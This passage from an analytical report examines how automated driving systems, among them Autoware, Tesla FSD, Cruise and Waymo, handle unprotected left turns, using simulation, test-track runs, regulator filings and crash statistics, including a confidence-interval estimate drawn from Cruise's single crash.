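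Autoware's braking may explain both extremes. A vehicle that always brakes at about 2 m/s² will seem overly cautious when the other car is far away and will hit it when it is close. In another of the 14 tasks, in which a car cut in from the next lane, Autoware braked at an average of 1.65 to 2.07 m/s² in every run, although the braking needed ranged from 0.11 to 4.88 m/s². Its braking in left turns varied more but followed a similar pattern. It braked harder than necessary in 119 collision-free runs where gentle braking was enough, and too weakly in all seven collisions.

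A larger safety margin would not correct this, because the vehicle was already rolling and less than 5 m from the conflict zone. It needed stronger brakes or software that would brake harder.

Autoware did far worse when it was going straight and another car turned left in front of it, colliding in 165 of 297 runs. In 63 of these, the other car began to turn when Autoware was at most 1.3 m from the conflict zone or already inside it, too late for braking to help. In the other 102, Autoware was 9 to 19 m away at 5 m/s, and steady braking at about 1.3 m/s² from the start would have stopped it before the conflict zone even from the nearest point. It braked late in 79 of these runs, after a median of 2.3 s, and never braked in the other 23.

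Autoware showed the same weakness in laps of the virtual site. When it had right of way, it did not respond to aggressive drivers approaching from the side until they had entered its path.

### On the test track

Simulated brakes and tyres are models too, so the next step is to test a real vehicle. At Mcity, the researchers tested a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving (FSD). This driver assistance system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must stay attentive. The Tesla drove straight at 20 mph while a low robotic platform carried a dummy car through a left turn in front of it. A car can run over the platform without serious damage to either.

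The Tesla avoided the dummy in all five tests, with at least one test at each level of difficulty. That is encouraging, but a system that failed 45% of such tests would still have a 5% chance of passing five in a row. The researchers did not test FSD making the left turn itself.

They also drove a real Lincoln running Autoware around the track among virtual cars, which the software treated as real. This combines real vehicle dynamics with traffic that cannot hurt anyone. The crashes resembled those in the simulation, which suggests that the simulated vehicle's handling had not caused them.

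### Supervised driving and the Tesla evidence

Testing on public roads usually begins with a human driver ready to take over, and that driver's actions affect the results. The driver can brake and prevent a crash that would have counted against the software, or press the accelerator and hide how long the software would have waited.

Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 Tesla users, most of whom had early test software called FSD Beta. Unprotected left turns were among the situations in which they took over. One driver said the car waited through a good break in traffic, then suddenly tried to go when "three cars come right toward me". Others said their car crept forward just as another car was crossing. Several pressed the accelerator because the car was too slow at junctions.

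Hesitation and badly timed starts can have the same cause. A vehicle that needs 4.4 s to clear the conflict zone has enough time in a 7 s gap if it starts immediately. If it hesitates for 3 s, only 4 s remain, which is 0.4 s less than it needs.

These accounts are historical because they concern software from 2023 or earlier. Nordhoff and De Winter recruited participants from online Tesla communities and did not measure how often each problem occurred, so the interviews show what kinds of failure existed but not how common they were.

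More recent evidence comes from regulators, though little of it concerns the choice of gap. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas with FSD. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) cites 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries. The most common allegations are that cars drove through red lights or entered oncoming lanes, in some cases during or after a turn. Other reports allege that cars turned from a lane marked for going straight, or went straight from a turn-only lane. None of the categories is specific to left turns into too short a gap.

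NHTSA had identified incidents in which FSD's commands led to traffic violations, but opening an investigation does not mean the agency has found the system defective. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for information about the same kinds of violation. As of April 2026, the two had held a series of meetings about them, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). NHTSA upgraded a separate investigation to a more advanced stage in March 2026.

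Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash* that a Tesla Model Y turning left in Batavia, Illinois, that month collided with an oncoming pickup truck that had right of way. The crash killed a passenger in the Tesla and injured its driver and two other people. Tesla's filing to NHTSA lists the driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" and the car's speed in the turn as 24 mph.

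The filing does not show whether FSD chose the gap or the driver overrode it, for example by pressing the accelerator. Tesla has video and data that could help answer this, but it redacted the account of the crash, the software version and whether it permits the system to operate on that road. The speed suggests that the car did not start from rest. At 24 mph, a car that takes half a second to begin braking and then slows at 6 m/s² needs 15 m to stop, so it would have passed its commit point well before the conflict zone.

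Tesla also runs a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, which began in June 2025 with human safety monitors in the cars. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) counts 14 crashes up to February 2026. EVWire lists 17 up to March, at an average speed of 5.9 mph.

At least two of them involved a left turn. In September 2025, a robotaxi waited in a centre turn lane until both oncoming lanes were clear and then made an unprotected left turn. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* records property damage at 6 mph and no injuries. In March 2026, another robotaxi was waiting at a flashing yellow arrow for an oncoming vehicle when the car behind drove into it. The driver behind may have expected the robotaxi to go. Waiting was presumably the right decision, so the second crash is evidence of the risk of waiting in traffic rather than of how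 well the robotaxi judges gaps.

### The Cruise crash of June 2022

The record of driverless cars is clearer because no supervisor can correct or cause a mistake. One of the best documented left-turn crashes involved Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, which described the crash in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), filed with NHTSA.

On June 3, 2022, a driverless Cruise vehicle began an unprotected left turn in San Francisco. An oncoming car was traveling at about 40 mph in a 25 mph zone, in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. The Cruise vehicle predicted that the car would turn right, into the street the Cruise vehicle was entering. A safety feature called the reflexive planner then braked hard to avoid a front-end collision. The oncoming car left the right-turn lane, went straight and hit the Cruise vehicle's right rear side.

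The police report named the other driver as most at fault, for speeding in a turn-only lane. Cruise argues that its vehicle had to choose between two risks and picked the one less likely to lead to a serious collision, given the information available at the time.

That defence is reasonable given the lane, but the car's speed was evidence against a right turn. On a dry road, a car can follow a curve with a 10 m radius at no more than about 8 m/s (19 mph). Slowing to that speed from 40 mph takes about 18 m, even with the hardest braking. If the car was closer to the corner than that and had not slowed, it could no longer have made the turn. A planner that was still considering both possibilities would have had reason to abandon its first prediction, although it might already have been too late to clear the junction.

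Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day. It stopped its vehicles from making unprotected left turns and reduced the area where they operated. On July 6 it released new software, which it said would have chosen a different path and avoided the collision. It then gradually reintroduced the turns. The formal recall, filed on August 29, covered the 80 vehicles that had run the old software.

The claim about the new software has the same weakness as any replay, because the oncoming driver might have acted differently if the Cruise vehicle had taken another path. The driver may have swerved out of the right-turn lane because the Cruise vehicle had stopped ahead.

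### What one crash in 123,560 turns can show

Cruise says this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. That is 8.1 per million turns, but an estimate based on one event is very uncertain.

The usual approach is to find the true rates compatible with the count. If crashes occur independently and the expected number is m, the probability of none is e^(−m) and the probability of exactly one is m·e^(−m). The chance of seeing one or more crashes is only 2.5% at m = 0.025, and the chance of seeing one or none is only 2.5% at m = 5.57. Dividing both values of m by 123,560 turns gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 45 crashes per million turns.

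At the low end of that range, 0.2 per million, a vehicle that makes ten such turns a day would have one crash of this kind in well over 1,000 years, compared with one about every six years at the high end, 45 per million. The range also extends both below and above 0.56 per million, the break-even risk in the earlier cost comparison, so Cruise's record cannot show whether its vehicles were waiting long enough.

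The count is also narrow because "such incident" refers only to a particular kind of crash, which Cruise defined after the crash had happened. Other kinds of left-turn collision could add to the total.

To show on the road, with 95% confidence, that the new software's rate was below 8.1 per million turns, Cruise would have needed about 370,000 turns without such a crash, three times as many as it had made before the repair.

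### Waymo's record

Waymo has the largest driverless record. Its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 15 injury crashes with other vehicles in its intersection category. Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have had 404 over the same distance in the same areas. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, so the record covers its cars both when turning and when going straight.

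This difference is too large to be due to chance. Applying the Cruise calculation to 15 crashes gives a range of about 8 to 25, which is 94% to 98% below the expected number, assuming the expected number is right.

The expected number is less certain than the count. Waymo raised it to allow for the 32% of human injury crashes that drivers do not report to the police. Without that adjustment, it would be about 275, and the reduction would still be about 95%. Waymo also adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require and published the list so that others can check it.

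The category includes other conflicts between vehicles at junctions as well as left turns across oncoming traffic, but the total still limits how badly Waymo could be doing on left turns. If these turns accounted for only a quarter of the 404 expected crashes, or 101, and for all 15 actual crashes, Waymo would still have had 85% fewer left-turn crashes than expected.

That would not prove that each turn was safer, because Waymo compares crashes per mile, and a robotaxi that avoids difficult left turns has fewer chances to crash in one. But avoiding turns is unlikely to explain most of the difference. To explain all of it, Waymo's cars would have to encounter 96% fewer conflicts at intersections than human drivers, even though they serve ordinary trips on city streets.

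Waymo's record also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, a gap that matters especially for left turns. If a through driver swerved to avoid a turning Waymo and hit a parked car, the crash would not count. Waymo excludes these cases because police data on human drivers do not count untouched vehicles either. This makes the comparison fair, but the comparison misses this kind of harm.

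Waymo's advantage was much smaller in front-to-rear crashes. It had 88 that caused injuries, nearly half of all its injury crashes, against 169 expected. The figures do not show how many of these happened while a Waymo was waiting to turn or had just stopped partway through one.

### An independent comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It covers 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars travelled about 50 million driverless miles. The researchers removed duplicate and irrelevant reports, then judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They counted 64 driverless Waymo crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had.

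IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as the 82% that Waymo reports for its much longer record. The agreement is reassuring because IIHS chose its own methods and has no obvious reason to favor Waymo. However, the published results do not separate intersections or left turns, so they do not confirm the intersection figure.

The results vary widely between cities.

| City | Police-reportable crashes, IIHS, 2021–2024 | Injury crashes, Waymo, through June 2026 |
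|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 71% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 65% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 90% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher | 84% lower |

The two columns measure different outcomes over different periods. The IIHS sample for Austin was small because Waymo began limited operation there only in 2024. The difference in San Francisco is harder to explain, but Waymo's adjustment for location probably contributes, because it compares the cars with human driving on the busier streets where they spend most of their time. The cars may also have improved, or they may be better at preventing injuries than at preventing minor crashes.

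These differences are a reason not to apply a national average to a particular junction. Left turns depend on speeds, blocked views and how readily local drivers give way, all of which vary between cities.

IIHS could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because US rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Nobody can therefore convert Tesla's 17 robotaxi crashes into a rate comparable to Waymo's. Even mileage is a poor measure of exposure for left turns, because the number of unprotected turns per mile can vary widely. Cruise's recall report gave the number of turns, which made it possible to calculate an estimate for this manoeuvre from a single crash.
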